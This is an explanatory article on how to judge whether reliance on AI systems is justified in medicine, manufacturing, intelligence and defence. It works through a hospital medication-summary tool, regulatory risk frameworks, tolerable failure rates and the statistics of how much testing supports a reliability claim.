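# Evaluating AI systems in medicine, manufacturing, intelligence and defence: when reliance on a model is justified

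## What it means to rely on a model

Evaluating an AI system means gathering evidence about how it behaves, usually so that someone can decide whether to use it. A rough impression is enough for many everyday purposes, but often not in medicine, manufacturing, intelligence analysis or defence, where a wrong output can injure a patient, spoil a product, mislead a government or get people killed. Engineers have long made similar decisions about aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems, and have developed strict methods for doing so. Those methods don't suit language models well, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it.

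A hospital might want a language model to summarise each patient's medication on arrival. The record might run to hundreds of pages, with old discharge letters, prescriptions, test results and a nurse's note that the patient stopped taking one tablet because it made her dizzy. The model reduces this to half a page, and the admitting doctor prescribes from it. The hospital has to decide whether the doctor may do so without reading the full record. The summary saves little time if the doctor must also read the record, but a doctor who relies on the summary alone will probably overlook any drug it omits.

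Errors of this kind do occur. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which can add phrases that nobody spoke and so put incorrect lists of prescribed drugs into medical records. The hospital cannot tell from this example how often to expect such errors, and Whisper transcribes speech, whereas the hospital's model would condense documents. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, come to AI from the engineering of safety-critical software, and their work provides much of the vocabulary for describing the hospital's problem.

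### Reliance, trust, accuracy and capability

Relying on a system means acting on its output without independently confirming that the output is right. If software summarises a patient's record and highlights certain entries, a doctor who checks only those entries is relying on the software for all the others. If she rereads the whole record, she isn't relying on the summary, even if she thinks highly of it.

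Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, and people can hold it for bad reasons. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby take from the security writer Bruce Schneier, we trust a friend to post a letter because we know the friend's character and motives, but we trust the postal service to deliver it because rules, managers and laws constrain what the service does. A chatbot that writes fluent, considerate prose invites the kind of trust we give a friend. Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of trust is inappropriate for AI because it has no technical basis and nobody can predict when the model will stop behaving well. They would allow only the trust that a technology's sound engineering justifies.

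Engineers call the justification for such confidence "assurance". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, so long as it operates within its defined scope. Users' confidence does not always match the grounds for it. Hospital staff may come to trust a summary tool that nobody has tested properly, or ignore a good one after a single embarrassing mistake.

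High average accuracy is also not enough to justify reliance. Suppose 99 of every 100 entries in the hospital's summaries are right. If each summary has ten entries and the errors are independent, nearly one summary in ten contains a mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). The average gives a missing vitamin tablet the same weight as a missing anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. And errors may be concentrated in the summaries of patients with the longest records, who take the most drugs and whose doctors would benefit most from a summary.

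Capability is different again. It is what a system can do when things go well. A model that answers hard medical examination questions has shown it can handle a good deal of medical language, but the hospital needs to know how often it drops a drug from a long, untidy record. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) says that a strong leaderboard position doesn't guarantee fitness for deployment. For a medical documentation system, it recommends tests built from clinician-patient summaries instead of multiple-choice questions.

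### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network that turns input text into output text. Doctors use it only as part of a larger system. Software selects which documents to give the model, a prompt (written instructions) specifies what it should produce, other software may check the result, and a screen shows the result to a doctor in a hurry. The hospital would rely on this whole system, including the doctor.

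Two hospitals could buy the same model and have very different failure rates if one gives it only the latest discharge letter, while the other retrieves the whole record and has a conventional program compare every drug in the summary with the pharmacy's list. Extra components can also introduce new kinds of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system that retrieves documents before answering can fail by fetching the wrong ones.

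Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. It assesses software only in its role in a particular function of a particular aircraft. By the same reasoning, a language model could not have a general safety certificate that applied across hospitals, though evidence of careful development would still be useful.

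*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by Adelard, a safety consultancy that advises the UK's nuclear regulator, similarly recommends considering the entire system before directing hazard analysis at the AI component. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and complain that attention shifts towards the model as AI does more of the system's work. That shift is understandable when a product consists of a general-purpose model with a little software around it, because there is little else to analyse.

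### Failures, hazards and harm

Suppose the patient takes warfarin, a common anticoagulant, and the summary omits it. The omission is a failure because the output departs from what the hospital specified or could reasonably expect. The doctor does not know about the warfarin and is about to prescribe ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely when taken with it. This situation is a hazard because it can lead to harm, in this case a bleed. If a pharmacist notices the combination in time, the failure and the hazard have both occurred, but the patient is unharmed.

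The three words need to be kept apart because the things they describe don't always occur together. A misspelt brand name is a failure that may create no hazard, and a hazard can arise even when the model has done its job. For example, a faithful summary of a hospital's record will mislead if the record still lists a drug that the patient's family doctor stopped last month. Bloomfield and Rushby call such cases system failures, in which parts that each work as intended combine badly, and they blame many of them on people who drew the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite a hazard analysis by Jatho and colleagues of a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs, which found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used the system.

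Hazards arise from the setting in which a model is used, and the model's developer is badly placed to find them. The developer doesn't know, for example, that a particular hospital's night staff work without a pharmacist, so someone at the hospital has to do the hazard analysis.

In the scheme that Bloomfield and Rushby use, a fault (the underlying cause, such as a design mistake) produces an error (a wrong internal state), which leads to a failure unless something corrects it first. Failures can be safe or unsafe. A train that halts when its signalling breaks down has failed safely, although it is delayed. Similarly, a hospital system would fail safely if it declined to summarise a badly scanned record and sent the doctor to the original.

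### Why a generative model is hard to test

AI systems with much narrower outputs have been in use for years. A predictive classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. A tester can collect X-rays with known diagnoses, run the classifier on them and count the missed cases and false alarms. People can dispute the diagnoses or whether the X-rays are typical, but the definition of a wrong answer is clear.

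A generative model produces open-ended output, such as text, code or actions. A single medication record has many acceptable summaries and even more unacceptable ones, and the mistakes are too varied to sort into a two-way table. A summary can leave out a drug, invent one, give the wrong dose, present a discontinued drug as current, or word a warning so mildly that a tired reader misses it. A person or another model must therefore judge each summary. Singapore AISI considers human graders the most reliable option but slow to scale, while a language model used as a grader can share the biases of the model under test.

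The grading problem arises because the model's task has no complete specification. An autopilot in its altitude-holding mode must keep the aircraft's height within a stated range, and a tester can check whether it does. But nobody can specify the acceptable summaries for every possible patient record. Adelard lists this general lack of specified behaviour, along with opaque decision-making, as a reason why hazard analysis for AI is so difficult and why testing has limits. For general-purpose assistants, Bloomfield and Rushby describe the working standard of correctness as "I know it when I see it", which is hard to turn into a test.

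A model can also produce different outputs from the same input. Language models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same record may yield a correct summary on one run and a faulty one on the next. A hospital that runs each test record once sees only one of the many summaries the model could produce for that record.

Developers of commercial models seldom disclose their training data in full, so a tester can't be sure that it didn't include the test cases or close copies of them. A hospital that buys a ready-made general-purpose model also can't alter the training data to reduce bias, as the builder of a custom model could. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a builder worried about racial bias might assign race at random in the training data, since simply deleting it could leave the model to infer race from postcodes.

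Providers frequently release new versions of their models, sometimes under the same product name, and test results for an old version are only a guide to how the new one will perform.

Some of this also applies to models that aren't generative. The X-ray classifier is opaque too, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the kind of neural network makes little difference to the fundamental difficulty of assuring it. But the classifier does produce an output that people can count.

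### Understanding and experience

Engineers can justify confidence that a system will rarely fail in two ways. They can examine how it works, conclude that its design and construction contain few or no faults, and infer that failures will be rare. Or they can count its failures in tests and in service. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that for the most dangerous systems, observing how they behave is never enough by itself, because no one could run enough tests.

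Their arithmetic gives a sense of how much it helps to understand a system. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is about even. If they have also examined it closely enough to be, say, 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same failure-free run lets them predict about ten times as far ahead.

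Aviation's record supports this, with a qualification. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from deficient requirements. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Even a thorough understanding of the mechanism therefore does not protect against a hazard that the analysts overlooked, whether the system is an aircraft or a language model in a hospital.

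Engineers mostly do not understand how a learned model produces its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs on the training examples are good. Developers hope that similar inputs will then produce similarly good outputs, but they have no strong method to guarantee it, and no engineer can point to the part of the network that makes it include warfarin. Researchers have begun to associate groups of artificial neurons with recognisable concepts, but in the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby judged that this was still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

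That leads evaluators to rely more on experience, but this evidence has its own weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby write that language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects". A test on a few hundred records will miss most of them. The usual benchmarks are even weaker evidence, because a statistically valid test has to draw its cases at random from the operational profile (the mix and frequency of inputs the system will receive in use), and benchmark designers rarely choose their questions that way.

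The two engineers recommend relying on the model as little as possible, which they call the dependability perspective. Other components, simple enough for engineers to understand fully, check the model's output while it runs and block or replace it when a check fails. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which engineers seek confidence in the model itself through careful training, tuning and internal safeguards, and they see a spectrum between the two. At the hospital, the program that compares the summary with the pharmacy's list is one such checker. It will catch a drug that is on the list but missing from the summary, but not the omission of the nurse's note about the tablet that made the patient dizzy. Reading that note takes something like a language model, so a checker that could do it would have the same weakness as the model it checks. Self-driving cars present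 the same difficulty, because an emergency brake also has to recognise pedestrians.

The force of Bloomfield and Rushby's pessimism about testing depends on the failure rate that a use can tolerate. Their pessimism is decisive for a flight-control computer, which must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. For less critical uses, they accept that statistically valid testing might provide adequate assurance, provided that its assumptions hold. The hospital has to argue from its own hazards whether a medication summary is one of those uses. It would do so in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

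For a system built around a learned model, most of that evidence will come from experience, in several forms. Failure rates measure how often each kind of wrong output occurs on inputs like those in real use. If a system's confidence is calibrated, its stated certainty matches how often it is right, so doctors can focus their checking on the doubtful entries. Tests in new conditions show whether results from one hospital, patient group or model version hold for another. Failure characterisation identifies what kinds of mistake occur, what triggers them, how serious they are and how easily anyone would notice them. Tests of human review measure how many wrong summaries a doctor catches with the time and screen she will have on the ward.

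## Defining the use and the failure rate it can tolerate

The hospital can't judge whether its summary tool fails too often until it has decided what failure rate it can tolerate, which depends on what doctors will do with the summaries. It should write down the intended use and the limit before anyone tests the tool. A team that sets the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to put it just above the failure rate the test measured.

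### From a use to a number

The context of use is the exact task, the users, the inputs and the part the output plays in a decision. The hospital might write that the tool lists the current medication of adults admitted as emergencies, using the hospital's own electronic records. The admitting doctor prescribes from the list without opening the record, and a pharmacist reviews the prescriptions the next morning. The description should also list exclusions, perhaps children and scanned paper records. Small details such as the timing of the pharmacist's review can change the risk considerably, because a wrong prescription can go uncorrected overnight.

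Next the team lists the hazards. For each kind of entry, it can ask what would happen if the entry were missing, invented, out of date or gave the wrong dose, and whether the doctor would notice. It then grades each hazard by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. A missing vitamin tablet might count as negligible and a missing anticoagulant as severe. It helps to grade severity before discussing frequency, because people easily underrate the severity of something they never expect to see.

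Each kind of failure then needs its own tolerable rate, and one way to find it is to start from the harm and work backwards. Suppose the hospital produces 20,000 summaries a year and decides that omitted anticoagulants may cause at most one serious bleed in five years, or 0.2 a year. Suppose also that the pharmacist misses one omission in ten, and that one in 20 of those she misses ends in a serious bleed. If r is the share of all summaries that omit an anticoagulant the patient takes, then

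20,000 × r × 0.1 × 0.05 ≤ 0.2

and r can be at most 0.002, or one summary in 500. Without the pharmacist the limit falls to one in 5,000, although the model is the same. These figures are invented, and a real hospital would struggle to find some of them, particularly the share of omissions that its pharmacists miss. Writing out the chain at least tells the hospital what it has to measure.

Finally, the team states what will happen if the hospital doesn't buy the tool: a tired doctor will skim the record at night, or a pharmacy technician will compile the list by hand. Both make mistakes, take time and cost money, so the case for the tool depends on how it compares with them.

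### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out a similar procedure in January 2025, in draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) doesn't cover drug discovery, or office work such as drafting a submission, and the hospital's tool would fall outside it too. But its reasoning carries over. A company following it would:

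1. state the question that the model will help to answer;
2. define the context of use;
3. assess the model risk;
4. plan how to establish that the model's output is credible;
5. carry out the plan;
6. document the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Model risk here means the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence is the severity and probability of harm from a wrong decision. The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model, so adding a second source of evidence can lower the influence but not the consequence.

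The guidance gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug under development sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction where nobody can treat it, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

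In the second case, an AI system uses images to check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

That second rating may be too low. Sampling will reveal a filling machine that has drifted out of adjustment, but it usually misses occasional underfilled vials. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a random sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of including one (1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02), so the manufacturer depends almost entirely on the AI system to find those vials. A second source of evidence lowers a model's influence only for the errors that source would catch. The hospital could make the same mistake by rating its tool's influence as low because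 doctors are free to open the full record, when in practice they don't.

The rating determines how much evidence the company needs. For a high-risk model, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and may ask for full details of the model, its data and its training, whereas for some low-risk models it may ask for very little.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. In June 2026, the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 version. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

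The central idea is better established than the draft. It comes from V&V 40, a 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for judging computer simulations of medical devices. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree common guidelines, has since adopted much the same scheme for computer models in drug development, including those that use machine learning. The US FDA published its final, non-binding version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), in June 2026. The European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect in the EU on 23 July 2026.

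V&V 40 was written for physics-based models, whose equations engineers can inspect. The FDA borrowed its method for deciding how much evidence a model needs. That method works equally well for a neural network, but the evidence is harder to produce when nobody can inspect the equations.

Other schemes for generative models also use two axes. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades engineers' uses of language models by autonomy, from assistance to full automation, and by the impact of an error. The FDA is considering a similar scheme for generative AI in medical devices. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency's discussion paper of August 2026 proposes rating a device by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation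 of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance.

All these schemes sort uses into grades such as low, medium and high. The grades help a regulator decide which uses to scrutinise most closely, but the hospital can't work out from a "high" rating whether it is acceptable for one summary in 500 to omit an anticoagulant.

### Target rates in safety engineering

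Older industries put numbers on the failure rate they can tolerate. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions, such as a system that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a band of permitted failure rates, on two scales. The low-demand scale is for functions needed no more than once a year, like most emergency shutdowns. The other is for functions needed more often, or that keep a machine safe continuously.

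| Level | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A low failure rate isn't enough to earn a SIL, because the standard also prescribes how engineers must design and verify the function.

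Mixing up the two scales can make a poor system look good. Suppose the hospital's tool omits an anticoagulant in one summary in 1,000. On the low-demand scale, that looks like SIL 2. But at 20,000 summaries a year, or about 2.3 an hour, the tool fails about 0.0023 times an hour, more than 200 times the worst rate allowed for SIL 1 on the other scale. The comparison is rough because not every omission is dangerous, but it shows that a tolerable rate is hard to interpret without its unit and the volume of use.

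Civil aviation sets stricter limits for more severe failures. Flight-control computers must meet the strictest, one catastrophic error in a billion hours, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists as a Federal Aviation Administration target. For large aircraft, the limit is roughly one in ten million hours for "hazardous" failures, which might seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and one in 100,000 hours for "major" failures, which noticeably reduce safety margins.

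British law also requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, combines this rule with fixed limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional cases. It regards a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable, and applies ALARP to risks between these limits.

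Meeting a target is therefore not enough under ALARP. Suppose the hospital's tool already omits anticoagulants less often than the limit allows. The hospital should still install the program that checks summaries against the pharmacy's list if the program is cheap and would catch half of the remaining omissions.

### When to skip the human review

The most expensive precaution is often a person who checks every output. A simple calculation shows when the check is worth its cost. Let p be the model's error rate, q the rate of errors that remain after a full human review, L the average loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected cost of each output is pL. With review it is c + qL. Skipping the review is cheaper only if pL is less than c + qL, or

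(p − q)L < c

Suppose an omitted anticoagulant costs £20,000 on average, including the many omissions that do no harm, and a doctor's review costs £10. One summary in 2,000 still omits the drug after review, so q is 0.0005. The hospital should skip the review only if p − q is below 10/20,000, which is also 0.0005. This means p must be below 0.001, or one omission in 1,000 summaries.

The threshold depends heavily on L. The hospital could accept a p of up to 0.0055 if L is £2,000, but only 0.00055 if L is £200,000. As L grows, the threshold approaches q, so when errors are very costly the unreviewed model has to be about as good as the model and the reviewer together. A review also catches more than one kind of error, so the hospital will undervalue it by looking only at anticoagulants. It should add up (p − q)L for every kind of error and compare the total with c.

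To apply ALARP, the hospital would count each pound of avoided harm as more than a pound. The courts have not set a multiplier, but if the hospital used three, p would have to be below about 0.00067.

Some losses don't fit this calculation. A death can't be undone, and an average loss per error puts a price on it. If one omission in 20 leads to a serious bleed, an L of £20,000 values each bleed at £400,000, and the hospital should ask whether it would defend that figure to a patient's family. Averages also hide rare disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint.

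The rule also does not account for who bears the loss. At a p of 0.0009, dropping the review would save the hospital £200,000 a year, and patients would suffer eight more omissions, a loss of £160,000 at the assumed L. Under the rule, this is a net gain of £40,000, even though the hospital keeps the savings and the bleeds happen to patients who had no say in the decision.

Sometimes nobody knows L, as when a faulty summary of intelligence reports makes a minister slightly too confident about a foreign government's plans. An analyst can instead calculate how large L would have to be for review to be worth its cost. With the same p, q and c, L would have to be £25,000. That settles whether to review if everyone agrees that an error costs far more or far less, but it doesn't help if their estimates range from nothing to the cost of a war.

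Even when L is known, the rule compares only two options, and both may be unacceptable. For a hospital without a pharmacist, the limit set earlier was one omission in 5,000 summaries, or 0.0002. A p of 0.0009 passes the cost test but is more than four times that limit. Full review lowers the rate only to 0.0005, which is still too high, so the hospital needs a further safeguard or shouldn't use the tool.

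### Better than people, or good enough?

Should the tool have to beat the doctor who now reads the record, or meet a limit that ignores how well the doctor does?

The argument for the human baseline is that patients are already exposed to doctors' mistakes. If doctors omit an anticoagulant from one list in 200 and the tool does so in one in 400, a hospital that rejects the tool for missing a target of one in 500 puts more patients at risk. The hospital can also measure this baseline by asking doctors to compile lists from the same records in the time they would have on the ward.

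The doctor's error rate can be too lenient a baseline, however. It may be high only because she is overworked, and a second doctor or better record-keeping might halve it. Beating her would then show only that the tool is better than a bad arrangement the hospital could have fixed anyway. Different doctors also make different mistakes, whereas a model may drop the same drug from every record with a certain layout, in every hospital that uses it. The model can therefore carry a much higher risk of a single large accident than doctors with the same error rate.

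According to Mintz, the FDA's discussion paper on generative devices also describes an evaluation the agency is considering, modelled partly on how clinicians earn their credentials. It would test knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, followed by confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. That confirmation is essential because examiners have much less basis for generalising from a sample of a model's abilities than from a sample of a doctor's, since they know roughly which abilities go together in people.

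An absolute limit gives builders a fixed target and doesn't loosen when people perform badly, but somebody has to choose the number. Aviation's limit of one in a billion came from a baseline, and was meant to ensure that new aircraft were no worse than old ones. Earlier aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. That gave an allowance of one in ten million hours for all such failures together. Dividing it among an assumed 100 or so potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft gave one in a billion hours for each.

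It makes sense for the hospital to set an absolute limit on the few failures that can kill or permanently injure, and to require for everything else that the tool do at least as well as the best alternative the hospital could realistically provide. The decision is harder when the tool causes a severe failure more often than the limit allows but still does better than every alternative, as might happen in a remote clinic with no doctor at night. Refusing the tool there would lead to more deaths, so the clinic has good reason to use it for now, provided it keeps looking for something better.

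### Where sectors differ

Evaluators in medicine, manufacturing, intelligence and defence can all follow this procedure, but five properties of the use affect what failure-rate limit they can set and what evidence they can collect.

The first is whether and when anyone learns the right answer, because nobody can count errors without it. A factory can measure a vial within minutes, but a hospital may discover a missing drug only when the patient bleeds, or never. An intelligence agency may wait years to find out whether a judgement was right.

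Errors also differ in whether anyone can reverse them. A manufacturer can quarantine a suspect batch before it ships, but a missile strike on the wrong building can't be undone. A higher error rate may be tolerable where there is time to correct mistakes.

An enemy can change its camouflage or plant false reports once it learns what a model looks for, whereas patients' records are not altered to confuse a summary tool. A failure rate measured before the enemy adapts may therefore be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

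The tolerable failure rate also depends on the fallback. A factory can often stop the line and a doctor can open the full record, though both take time. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds, and doing nothing can be their most dangerous choice.

Finally, uses differ in who has to accept the evidence. A drug company must satisfy a regulator that can inspect its data and refuse approval. An intelligence agency may have to persuade only its own managers and perhaps a small oversight body with the right clearances, which means far fewer outsiders can check its argument for mistakes.

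## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

Suppose the hospital has set its limit at one omitted anticoagulant in 500 summaries. It runs the tool on 200 old records and finds no omissions. A tool that omitted the drug from one summary in 100 would still summarise 200 records without an omission about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), so the hospital can't yet rule out an omission rate five times its limit.

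### The 3/n rule

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,500 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/1,500, or one in 500. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) traces the rule to statistical work from 1934 and 1983.

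One failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, because the tester must allow for every rate that could plausibly produce at most one failure.

| Claimed limit | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
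| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

The 95% means that a tool worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this tool meets the limit. To calculate that probability, the hospital also needs a pre-test estimate of how good the tool is likely to be.

A good tool can easily fail a test this strict. A tool that omits the drug once in 1,000 summaries, half the rate the hospital allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 records without an omission. If the hospital tested about 5,260 records and allowed up to five omissions, the standard of proof would be the same and the tool's chance of passing would rise to 57%. A hospital that can run only the smallest test should expect to reject some tools it should have bought.

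### Rates beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testing cannot show that a system meets the failure rates aviation requires. They consider a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

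The two NASA researchers also examine possible shortcuts, such as fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight computer's target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

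Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is tiny. But suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

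They do allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. The hospital's tool is a little like this, because it produces only two or three summaries an hour in use but could process thousands of old records overnight. However, someone also has to check whether each output is right. If a pharmacist needs 20 minutes per record, 1,500 records take 500 hours, and 15,000 take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

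The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is the source of the earlier claim that a system that has run without failing has an even chance of running as long again without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failing. If we count summaries instead of hours, the hospital's 1,500 trials without an omission would give it only about a 7% chance of getting through a year of 20,000 summaries without one.

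Testing also becomes less productive as a system improves, because testers tend to meet the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system that had to be tested for 22 times its average time between failures to reach one level of reliability, and for 70 times to reach a level less than four times higher. They also report that, in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

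Neither paper rules out testing for more modest claims. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who wrongly credit them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The feasible claim depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

### The argument over self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same arithmetic to cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times more common than deaths, so a few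 million miles without an injury would be enough to support the same claim about injuries.

A larger fleet can cover the test distance much sooner. In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but passengers and pedestrians would be part of the test. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, and a company can't make that decision using evidence from 100,000 cars already on public roads.

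The hospital is better placed to run these tests because it can try the tool on every new admission while doctors continue to read the full records. It can collect thousands of trials this way without anyone relying on a summary. A car company can run similar tests with a safety driver, although the driver may not react in time.

Strigini concedes that the calculation is normally wrong to assume that the car and its conditions don't change. He defends the assumption as a best case, because a claim that fails even when all the past mileage counts as relevant is certainly too optimistic.

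### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian inference can take into account what the hospital already knows about the tool, which a count of trials without a failure leaves out. The assessor states how probable each failure rate seemed before the test (the prior) and updates those probabilities with the results.

Choosing the prior is the difficulty, because few people can defend an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Analysts therefore often choose a mathematically convenient curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that this adds unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion depends heavily on them when failures are few or absent. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only three numbers: an engineering goal for the failure rate, the confidence that the system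 already meets it, and the lowest failure rate any such system could have. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with these numbers.

For a clean run, the worst case is easy to describe. If the tool meets its goal ε, it only just meets it. If it misses the goal, its failure rate is just above the limit p, where a clean run is least surprising. With θ for the earlier confidence, the confidence after n clean trials that the tool is within the limit is at least

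θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the hospital's limit is one omission in 500 and the developer's goal was one in 5,000. If the hospital was 90% confident before testing that the tool met the goal, it needs about 415 trials without an omission to be 95% confident that the tool meets the limit. It needs about 865 if it was 80% confident, and none if it was already 95% confident. If it was only 50% confident, it needs about 1,630, which is more than the 3/n rule requires. Any reduction in trials comes entirely from the hospital's earlier confidence, so the hospital must be able to justify that figure.

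One failure can eliminate the advantage. Suppose the hospital starts with 90% confidence, sets the floor at one omission in 100,000, and then finds one omission in those 415 trials. Its guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 9%. In the worst case after an omission, a tool that met its goal would hardly ever fail, so the omission is strong evidence that this tool did not meet it. A prior that was cautious for a run without failures would give far too much confidence here. Salako and Muhammad (2025) make this point in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* when they describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute".

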